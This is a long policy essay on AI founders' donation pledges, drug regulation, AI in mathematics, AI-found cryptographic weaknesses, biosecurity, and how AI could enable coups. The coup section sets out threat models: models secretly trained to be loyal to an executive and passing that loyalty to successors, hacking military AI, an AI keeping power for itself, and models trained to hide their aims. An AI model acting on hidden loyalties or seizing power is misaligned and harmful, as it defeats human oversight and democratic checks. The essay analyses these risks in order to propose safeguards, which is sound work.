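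OpenAI once had something similar to a windfall clause. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit. The restructuring of October 2025 abolished the cap before OpenAI had made a profit. In exchange, the non-profit got its 26% stake and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This may be worth more to the non-profit than the cap in most futures, but it is worth less in those with extreme profits, which are the ones a windfall clause is meant for.

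Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also has a rising scale, under which the board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value grows by 50%. If each 50% is measured from the previous step, a tenfold rise in value would include five steps and could take the fund from 5% to 15%. But each addition is at the board's discretion, so the company is committed only to the first 5%.

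Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The founders could make their own pledges more reliable by fixing the amount and dates in a binding agreement with independent trustees, and they could choose the recipients later. A timetable would help even without a contract. In 2025 Bill Gates announced that his foundation would spend about $200 billion and close by the end of 2045, so anyone can check whether it is on schedule.

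### Who chose the donors?

Voters did not elect Anthropic's founders to set priorities for medical research and cannot vote them out. Critics raised the same objection to Rockefeller when he asked Congress to charter his foundation in 1910, which they saw as an attempt to turn a monopolist's fortune into permanent influence. His advisers offered to let a group that included the president and the chief justice veto its trustees, but Congress still refused, and he obtained a charter from New York State.

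In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that large foundations let the rich exercise power with little accountability and with a public subsidy through the tax system. He still defends them in one role, as a source of experiments that are too risky or too slow for politicians who face regular elections. By that standard, public health datasets and AI safety research are good uses of private money, but income support for the unemployed is not, because people should not have to depend on a billionaire's continued interest.

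Pollard's article gives the example of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals and expects the AI boom to bring more support for animal causes. Few electorates would vote to fund such research. A critic of philanthropy would conclude that the money should have gone elsewhere, and a supporter would answer that voters have often neglected those who cannot vote, including foreigners. Elected governments can also drop people who depend on them, as the US government did in January 2025 when it froze most foreign aid and disrupted PEPFAR.

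Donors can let others make some of the decisions. Carnegie built libraries only for towns that supplied the land and promised to spend a tenth of the building's cost each year on running the library, so local governments had to want one. Cash transfers let recipients decide how to spend the money. Gifts from thousands of Anthropic employees should reflect a wider range of opinions than gifts from seven founders, though people who work for the same company in the same city may not differ much.

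### Gifts instead of taxes

Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*, reports that critics say AI companies give to win goodwill while the public is worried about jobs and the dangers of AI. Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund eight days before it filed to sell shares. A reputation for generosity may help a company resist a levy, and legislators may see less need for one.

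Gifts also reduce tax revenue. The founders paid almost nothing for their shares, so if they sold $112 billion worth, they would owe roughly $27 billion in federal capital gains tax. They owe none on shares they give to charity, and they can deduct part of the gift from their other income. The actual loss is probably smaller, because many founders never sell most of their shares.

In the same essay, Amodei writes that an economic problem this large will ultimately need government action, so he is not presenting giving as a substitute for taxes. That answers the charge of hypocrisy, but not the worry about what legislators will do. The simplest protection is for Congress to set taxes as though the pledges did not exist, and to allow deductions only for money that has reached a working charity. If the founders then keep their word, the public will benefit from both the taxes and the donations.

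### Giving away shares but not votes

A founder could give away 98% of their Anthropic shares and still help to control the company. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each has a say in how to cast those votes as long as they keep 2% of their original ordinary shares (Sataua). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the special share carries no right to the company's money, so it is worth nothing to a charity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely.

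The defence of this arrangement is that ordinary shareholders might push the company to spend less on safety and give less away, and that a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. But the pledges cover only wealth, and Amodei wrote in January that the people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away their power as well.

The founders would also stay rich enough to keep their political influence. After giving away 80% of their shares, they would still have about $28 billion at the November price, or $4 billion each. Each founder's share would be about 100 times the $40 million that Anthropic has given in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

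## Can scientific and medical institutions cope with a flood of discoveries?

In his June essay, Amodei says a newly discovered drug typically needs seven to eight years of testing before doctors can prescribe it, both in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses new medicines, and in Europe, where the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does. He warns that without reforms, a surge of AI-designed drugs would "jam or overload" the system.

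### From laboratory to pharmacy

Researchers usually start with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and design a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule's toxicity in cells and animals before a company begins trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety and dosing in a few dozen volunteers, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in perhaps a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. The regulator then reviews the results.

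*How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, estimates how long each stage takes and how many candidates pass it. The figures are old, but the stages from Phase 1 onwards add up to eight years, close to Amodei's number. The table starts from these estimates, and its last two columns are illustrative guesses about what reform might achieve.

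| Stage | Share that pass | Years now | If discovery is instant | With simulations and stronger drugs too | With approval on an early measurement too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a drug | 51% | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 69% | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Phase 1 | 54% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 2 | 34% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase 3 | 70% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0 (after approval) |
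| Application and review | 91% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 13.5 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

If drug discovery were instant, the wait for a new drug would shrink by only a third. A drug designed on the first day of 2027 would still not reach pharmacies until 2036. Amodei hopes for 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, but most of that period would pass before patients received the first of the new drugs.

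The Covid-19 vaccines were developed in record time. Britain authorised the first one 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies overlapped the trial phases and began manufacturing before they had results, because governments had promised to buy the doses. The trials also produced results quickly because the disease was so widespread. The main trial of the Pfizer vaccine needed only 170 infections among its roughly 43,000 participants. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, it would take years for enough people to fall ill.

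Better drugs would shorten some trials without any change in the rules. A standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect needs roughly

n = 16(σ/δ)²

patients in each group, where δ is the average benefit and σ measures how much patients vary. If the benefit is a fifth of σ, each group needs 400 patients. If the drug works twice as well, each group needs only 100. But a small trial says little about rare side effects. When nobody in a trial of N patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N. That is one in 1,000 after a trial of 3,000 people, but one in 67 after a trial of 200. Regulators that accept smaller trials therefore need to watch patients much more closely after approval.

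### Replacing experiments with models

Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI methods, so companies can use the methods as soon as they work. A model of how the body absorbs and responds to a drug could reduce the number of doses to test. Predictions of toxicity could replace some animal studies. A "synthetic control arm" would compare treated patients with the records of similar untreated people, so companies could recruit fewer patients for a placebo group. He also suggests developing surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for health outcomes, as tumour size can for survival.

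Regulators already accept limited versions of all of these. In 2018 the FDA approved a more convenient schedule for the cancer drug nivolumab based largely on modelling. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase them out, starting with antibody drugs. Animal tests are also a poor standard. In 2006 six men in London nearly died in an antibody's first human trial, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys.

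In 2017 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved Brineura, a treatment for a fatal childhood brain disease, after a trial that compared 22 treated children with 42 untreated children from earlier records. In 2022 the EMA endorsed a statistical method that predicts how each patient would have fared without treatment, so a trial can use a smaller control group. Both agencies have since accepted an AI tool that helps pathologists read liver biopsies in trials, the EMA in March 2025 and the FDA that December. These decisions let AI support a trial, but regulators are still far from accepting a simulation as proof that a drug works.

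Setting standards in advance is the best part of Amodei's plan, because little is lost if the methods never work. But models and synthetic controls rely on data from past patients, which becomes less representative of current patients the faster medicine improves. If ordinary care gets better every year, a mediocre drug tested in 2030 will look impressive when the patients who take it are compared with patients from 2026. Amodei also expects AI to invent new forms of therapy, and existing data would be least informative about those. Trials should therefore keep at least a small randomised comparison group whenever that is ethical.

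### When early measurements mislead

Approving drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements used in place of outcomes such as survival, would save the most time but is also the riskiest of these reforms. After a heart attack, people with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A placebo-controlled trial later found that two of these drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular beats. Over an average follow-up of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

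Amodei thinks surrogates are particularly important for ageing and brain diseases, where the evidence for them is mixed. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, although its two large trials had produced conflicting results on whether it helped patients think. The EMA refused to approve it, and its maker abandoned it in 2024. Lecanemab, a later drug that also clears amyloid, slowed patients' decline by a modest 27% over 18 months. Amyloid clearance therefore had some value as a surrogate, but nobody could have used it to predict how much a new drug would help.

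Surrogates have also saved many lives. The FDA created its accelerated approval programme in 1992 partly for HIV drugs, and the amount of virus in the blood turned out to be a good guide to survival. The record is worse for cancer drugs. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* covered 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, trials had confirmed a clinical benefit for only 43% of them.

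A temporary approval would be a sensible compromise. The company could sell the drug once it had a good surrogate result, but the approval would lapse on a fixed date unless a trial had shown that patients lived longer or felt better. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants early approval. This matters because once patients can buy the drug, they have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

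### More trials, and more people to run them

Faster regulation doesn't help if there are too few hospitals and patients to test the drugs. On Paul's figures, about eight and a half candidates enter Phase 1 for every drug that regulators approve, so AI could save much early testing by choosing better candidates. It could save much less in Phase 3, the most expensive stage, because each approval now takes about 1.6 Phase 3 programmes and even a perfect candidate would need one. Even if every candidate succeeded, five times as many new drugs would require more than three times as many Phase 3 programmes.

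A permanent trial network would help. In March 2020 British researchers started RECOVERY, a trial of Covid treatments simple enough for busy hospitals to run alongside ordinary care. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A government could keep such a network open for common diseases, adding new drugs and dropping those that fail. Regulators would also need more staff. American companies pay more than $4 million for each full application, so the fees from a surge of drugs would help fund more reviewers, but reviewers take years to train. In 2025, however, the US government announced cuts of about 3,500 jobs at the FDA.

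Public science programmes have so far put more effort into producing discoveries than into testing them. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, data and robots into a platform for AI-assisted research. The department aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, a modest goal compared with Amodei's forecast. The philanthropists Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg have made AI models of cells the main work of their Biohub institutes, which plan to have 10,000 specialised chips by 2028. Such programmes could bring more drugs to Phase 1, but the same money might do more for patients if some of it paid for trials.

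### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematicians have already faced a flood of discoveries. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration protesting the way AI companies were solving famous problems. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, explained that the signatories had skipped a wider consultation because the matter was so urgent. AI had settled one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier, according to Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

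The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that companies treat the number of solved problems as a score. A famous problem is valuable mainly because solving it has usually required a new idea, which mathematicians then discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. An answer without such an idea skips most of this process. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the declaration, adds that companies rushed out some results before anyone had written them up properly, identified what was new or cited earlier work, which led to disputes over credit and plagiarism.

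The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November shows what the medallists meant. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer confirmed that it was correct before any person understood it. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

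Others think the profession will adapt. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He pointed out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and argued that groups of mathematicians could interpret AI's proofs in the same way. Nguyen works for one of the companies in question, but his argument is reasonable as long as enough mathematicians remain to interpret the proofs.

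It is no longer certain that young mathematicians will stay in academia. Three graduate students at MIT surveyed 268 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, and close to 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. More than three-quarters said the speed of AI was reducing their motivation. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet more than 60% paid for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected to find it harder to get an academic post. The survey spread informally, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who say they are less likely to stay may not leave. But nearly all the replies came in before the Riemann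 proof, which is unlikely to have reassured anyone.

### What other sciences could learn from it

Mathematicians have a great advantage over other scientists because a computer can check a proof. Even so, someone has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means, which often takes an expert, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). No program can verify that a drug works or that a new material will last twenty years. In those fields, AI could produce plausible claims far faster than laboratories could test them, and false ones would be harder to weed out.

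Funders should therefore pay for checking and explaining results as well as producing them. They could also protect the supply of people able to do this work by funding fellowships. Fellowships for 1,000 young researchers at $100,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about 0.2% of the budget of the National Institutes of Health. Governments could also cover students' computing costs. The Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement by mathematicians, calls for public computing infrastructure as an alternative to companies' systems, The Next Web reports.

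*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes changing training and hiring to judge young mathematicians less by their papers, which AI can now help anyone write, and more by talks, oral examinations, mentoring and work with others. The idea would suit most sciences, but it takes far more of senior researchers' time than counting papers, and interviews can favour confident speakers over better researchers.

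Journals could require authors to describe how they used AI and to release enough for others to repeat the work. Companies have commercial reasons to resist. Scientific American gives the example of Google DeepMind, which announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three hard competition problems but took more than a year to publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal. Journals can refuse papers that omit methods, but a company that only wants publicity can announce its results without publishing in a journal.

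### A discovery too dangerous to publish

Some discoveries should not be published by default. Encryption, which keeps bank transfers and private messages secret, relies on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a key. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* disclosed two weaknesses that the company's Mythos Preview model had helped to find. Neither affected any system in use, so there was little reason to keep them secret.

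Later findings were more serious. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal it, and it is unclear whether every company agreed. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has since disputed these accounts.

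On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public, named no affected method and announced no pause. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They advised everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that use different mathematics to resist quantum computers, and promised to move their own systems by mid-2027.

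A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why the switch is urgent even if nobody can break the old methods yet. Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. If the data must stay secret for s years, the switch takes m years, and somebody breaks the old method in t years, then some secrets will leak if

s + m > t

Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 20 years and needs four years to switch to new encryption. Some of those records could be exposed too early if anyone breaks its current encryption within 24 years. In June, President Trump ordered federal agencies to protect their most important systems between 2030 and 2031 and the rest by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but AI may have made those deadlines too late.

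Pausing research would increase t only if nobody else made the same discovery. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against relying on that. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants companies to disclose dangerous findings carefully and allow time for repairs. She opposes slowing the research itself because mathematical discoveries cannot be kept inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field. But two of the companies doing this research independently found weaknesses within months, which supports her argument.

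The case for a pause is stronger than she allows in one respect. No upgrade can protect messages that spies have already stored, so only delaying an attack helps with those. Turning a weakness into a working attack would also give thieves something much more valuable to steal. The companies could reasonably stop once they know which methods to replace, and keep studying whether the replacements are sound.

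The government handled the most difficult part fairly well. The NSA's guidance told operators which methods to remove without revealing how, or even whether, anyone could attack them. The government's public messages were less clear. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true, but outsiders had no way to judge. Before publishing a separate theoretical result in November, Anthropic showed it to a group of outside cryptographers. A similar group, sworn to secrecy, could assess findings like these and tell the public how worried to be.

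### DNA orders

How long a finding is kept secret should depend on how long it takes to fix the weakness it exposes. Researchers who find a bug in a program often give its maker 90 days before they publish. Replacing a broken encryption method takes years. For some biological discoveries there may be no fix, in which case it is sensible to keep them secret indefinitely.

In January Amodei gave the example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Existing organisms might be unable to digest or resist them. A group of prominent scientists warned in 2024 against creating such organisms, which they thought might be possible within one to a few decades. Little would be lost by giving up this research, apart from some possible medicines, whereas if cryptographers stopped looking for weaknesses, everyone would be left relying on faulty codes.

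Screening DNA orders can also make dangerous biology harder to carry out. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Many companies do this voluntarily, but Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no federal law required American suppliers to screen orders. A 2024 White House policy would have required researchers with federal grants to use suppliers that screen, but an executive order sent it back for revision in May 2025.

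A legal requirement to screen DNA orders should cover every supplier, because one that doesn't screen undoes much of the work of the others. It would add some cost and delay for honest customers, and machines that print DNA in customers' own laboratories would need similar checks. Screening software also has to improve as AI does. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI tools could help some dangerous designs get past it. They worked privately with suppliers on a fix for months before publishing, and left the most sensitive data with an organisation that vets anyone who asks for it. This is a good way to handle a hazard that defenders can fix.

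AI companies can add a further barrier by filtering their models' answers. Amodei reports that the filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, which gives a less careful competitor a reason to skip them.

### Defences that work before anyone has a vaccine

If prevention fails, defenders start at a disadvantage because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to detect it, design and manufacture a vaccine, and deliver it to millions of others. If infections double every four days, a four-week delay in noticing an outbreak means 128 times as many cases. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants the world to be able to produce a new vaccine within 100 days. That would be much faster than the 326 days, but infections could still double 25 times in that time. Amodei therefore expects prevention to remain the main protection for now.

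Some defences work against almost any airborne disease, including one that nobody has identified. If each infected person would normally infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once protective measures cut transmission by more than two-thirds. Good masks and cleaner indoor air could do this together even if neither could alone. If each cut transmission by 45%, and their effects were independent, each case would lead to

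3 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.9

new ones. Amodei's list includes both, along with early detection, rapid vaccines and treatments for the likeliest agents. One way to clean the air is with far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs and appears to be much safer for people than the ordinary kind, though it needs more safety research before governments install it widely.

Companies will not build enough pandemic defences without public money, because hardly anyone buys protective equipment before a pandemic. Governments could place advance orders, as they did for Covid vaccines, and agree beforehand how to run emergency trials. The trial networks and faster reviews that would bring AI-designed drugs to patients would also help bring them a vaccine during a pandemic.

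## What would stop a government or company from using AI to seize power?

Stopping rulers from seizing power has usually depended on other people refusing to help them. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Several commanders refused orders, and within three hours lawmakers had met there and voted to end martial law. Stefan Torges, in Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, thinks the refusals probably prevented something much worse.

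### When nobody can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could eventually replace both the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order and the workers who keep the economy going, and that the AI's owners could make it loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force.

Suppose an order to arrest the legislature needs the cooperation of 20 officers, and each has a one-in-five chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

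(1 − 0.2)²⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, and every copy responds to the order in the same way, the chance is 80%. Real officers watch each other, and coups often succeed because soldiers think resistance is hopeless, so 1% is too optimistic. The copies are still a much weaker check. Using three independently developed models would bring the figure down only to about 51%.

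Forethought describes several routes to a coup:

- A head of state insists that military AI obey him, and its designers never settle what it should do if his order is illegal.
- An AI company's chief executive has its models secretly trained to serve him. Those models help build their successors and pass on the loyalty, until the army buys one.
- Someone with far better hacking AI than anyone else takes over the military's machines.
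- A company with automated factories builds its own weapons before the government notices.

People plotting a coup wouldn't need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside. An elected leader might not need weapons. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and AI could let a president enforce every minor law against his opponents.

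All of these routes require AI much more capable than the models of 2025, and most also require governments or armies to have adopted it widely. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 this deception was still easy to detect. A plotter would also have to trust the AI not to keep the power for itself, a risk that should deter careful people but perhaps not those who attempt coups.

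### Weapons that answer to a court

In June 2026 Amodei proposed four limits on the state. One would make autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers.

American soldiers must refuse plainly illegal orders. A military court can punish those who don't, but it can't punish a drone. The main rule for autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, but it doesn't need Congress's approval. Torges points out that the department could rescind the directive at any time, and that no specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI, which might one day command whole battalions.

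Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal panel an off switch for AI weapons, training the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate authority, or both. Training alone is risky, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal, and a president with excellent AI lawyers could make an illegal order look lawful. Forethought would build in an off switch that works regardless of what the model has learned. But an enemy who hacked the switch could disarm the country, and a judge can use it only after hearing about the abuse.

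Dividing command is a better safeguard because it works before anything goes wrong. Each officer could control only a small group of weapons, or large operations could require several people's approval. This would slow the weapons down in a war, so Congress might require divided command only for large operations and for any use inside the United States. Torges thinks such rules have a realistic chance of passing because Congress has to pass a defence bill every year.

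### Autonomous weapons at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing the law inside the United States, but the Insurrection Act lets a president deploy them if he decides that unrest has made ordinary enforcement impracticable. Neither law restricts the police. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. A person made that decision, but no federal law specifically forbids police from letting a machine decide to kill someone.

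Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons from all domestic use, including policing. The ban would be simple to write, but a country might need such weapons to stop a foreign drone attack on one of its cities. Forethought suggests allowing their use at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. A president could abuse that exception by calling protesters foreign agents. Letting the weapons fire only at other machines would leave less room for abuse.

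Someone staging a coup would ignore the ban, so it has to work before a coup begins. It could stop police forces from buying the weapons, and the law could require manufacturers to design military versions to shut down inside the country's borders.

### Buying what a warrant would protect

Police usually need a warrant to search someone's home, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires a court's approval for most intelligence wiretaps of people in the United States. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, police have also generally needed a warrant to get detailed records of a phone's past movements from a phone company. But an agency can buy similar location data from a data broker without asking a judge.

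So far, a shortage of analysts has limited what agencies can do with personal data. At one hour per person, studying the records of 270 million American adults would take 135,000 analysts a full year. A million copies of powerful AI, each working at ten times human speed, could do it in 27 hours.

Amodei wants to close the loophole that lets US agencies buy personal data from brokers without a court order. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate did not pass it. Opponents argue that foreign governments could still buy the data, so the law would handicap only American agencies. That argument supports restricting what brokers sell to anyone, but it is a weak reason to exempt the US government, which can arrest the people it watches. Even with the reform, agencies could still analyse tax records,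 public posts and other data they already have, so Congress would need to limit the analysis as well as the purchases.

### AI advice as good as the government's

The Sixth Amendment guarantees criminal defendants a lawyer, and the state pays if they can't afford one. In disputes with federal agencies, people can generally bring a lawyer at their own expense and ask a court to overturn an arbitrary decision. Neither rule entitles anyone to AI. The closest precedent may be a 1985 Supreme Court ruling that a poor defendant whose sanity is a significant issue at trial must have access to a psychiatrist.

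Amodei would give any person or organisation facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in the case. This matters most to people with little money, who often have no lawyer when they face an agency. But an agency could still have an advantage if it ran thousands of copies of a model against a defendant's one, so a fair rule would also have to cover computing budgets.

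A recent executive order already makes equal access harder, because Torges reports that it gives parts of the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Congress could bar agencies from using a model in a legal case until the opposing side can use it too.

### Limits inside companies

Ordinary company law mainly protects shareholders, who might profit if their company became more powerful than the state. In January Amodei suggested that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let one person use large amounts of compute without accountability, or use their products for propaganda. A chief executive could break these promises, but staff and journalists would at least know what counted as a breach.

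Controls on training would be harder to evade. Forethought recommends that different teams handle different stages of a model's development, that several people review the code, and that outside auditors search the training data for signs of a hidden loyalty. The company would also record a hash of the finished weights in several safe places, so that any later change to the model could be detected. These controls have to apply to senior executives, who are the most likely to have both the access and the motive to tamper with a model. The controls would also slow research, which would give executives a plausible excuse to remove them.

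### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in dividing control. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes, while its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and can remove the directors it elects. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their votes follow those of the public shareholders. The founders' special share disappears once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

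Founder control is common in technology. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. The trust is unusual, and on paper it is powerful because a board majority can dismiss the chief executive.

But the trust has not always had that majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that before the share sale the trust chose four of the seven directors. One of them resigned in May and had not been replaced by early October, so the trust had chosen only three of the six remaining directors. If the board had split evenly, Amodei, as chief executive, would normally have had the casting vote. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

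The trustees choose their own successors. The agreement governing the trust was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not check how shareholders might change or dissolve it. After reading the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its four members in October were a health charity's chief executive, the head of the think tank CNAS, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

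OpenAI's experience suggests that a board's formal powers may matter less than support from staff and investors. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic's employees own shares too, and might also side with their chief executive. They could equally resist a founder who tried to misuse the company's models, but only while the company needs their work. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the staff's power to refuse may be among the first checks to disappear.

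### Policies that strengthen the state

Many measures meant to make AI safer would also give governments more control over it. If a testing agency blocks a model's release while the army or intelligence services keep using it, officials have the exclusive access that Forethought considers dangerous. Rules against political favouritism don't solve this, because the agency could treat every company alike and still leave the government with exclusive access. A better rule would apply the block to the government as well, unless a court or a congressional committee approved an exception.

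Export controls weaken the Chinese government, which Amodei ranks as the gravest threat, but leave more of the world's compute within reach of American officials. If democracy failed in the United States, other countries would have less power to resist the American government. Sharing chips among democracies, as Amodei proposes, would reduce that risk. He also wants those democracies to produce AI-powered drones together. A large drone fleet is what a coup would need, so they should set rules on who commands the drones before they build the fleet. Taxing AI also carries a political risk. Governments that depend on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, and Forethought fears the same of governments that depend on revenue from AI companies.

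Anthropic has already refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws. Amodei's proposals would write similar limits into law, which would also mean Anthropic no longer had to defend them alone.

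When a government operation is secret, a company's refusal to help may be one of the few checks left, though an elected government has good reason to object when a private company sets limits on national defence. This check is unreliable because, as Torges notes, government contracts often forbid the company to keep any record of how officials use its models. He would require agencies to log their use of AI and automatically report suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee. Those bodies would need capable AI of their own to read the logs.

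### Who should have access?

A coup depends on having much better AI than everyone else, so the most direct defence is to share it. If opposition parties, courts and rival companies have equally good models, they can expose a plot, find a hidden loyalty in an AI system or counter a legal trick. For the same reason, Forethought opposes merging the frontier companies into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A merger could improve security and end the race between companies, but no outsider would know enough to check the project's models.

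Spreading powerful models among more holders makes a coup harder but gives thieves more targets. Terrorists don't need an advantage over anyone, so a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is just as dangerous if everybody has it. If each holder has a 1% chance a year of losing the weights to theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 5% with five holders and 99% with 500. Five independent holders already make it hard for one person to keep an exclusive lead, so they provide most of the protection against a coup at a fairly low risk of theft.

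Forethought would therefore share different abilities with different people.

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | A few government bodies that oversee each other |
| Hacking | Defenders of critical systems first, then others |
| AI research | Company staff and outside auditors |
| Planning and strategy | Usually everyone |

One model may have all four abilities, so a developer has to separate them with filters. The filters work while the model runs on the developer's computers, but anyone with the weights can remove them. The public would therefore usually get supervised access, which a company or government could cut off in a crisis, when people needed it most. Courts, legislatures and allied governments could guard against this by keeping their own copies of the weights in secure datacentres, with enough chips to run them.
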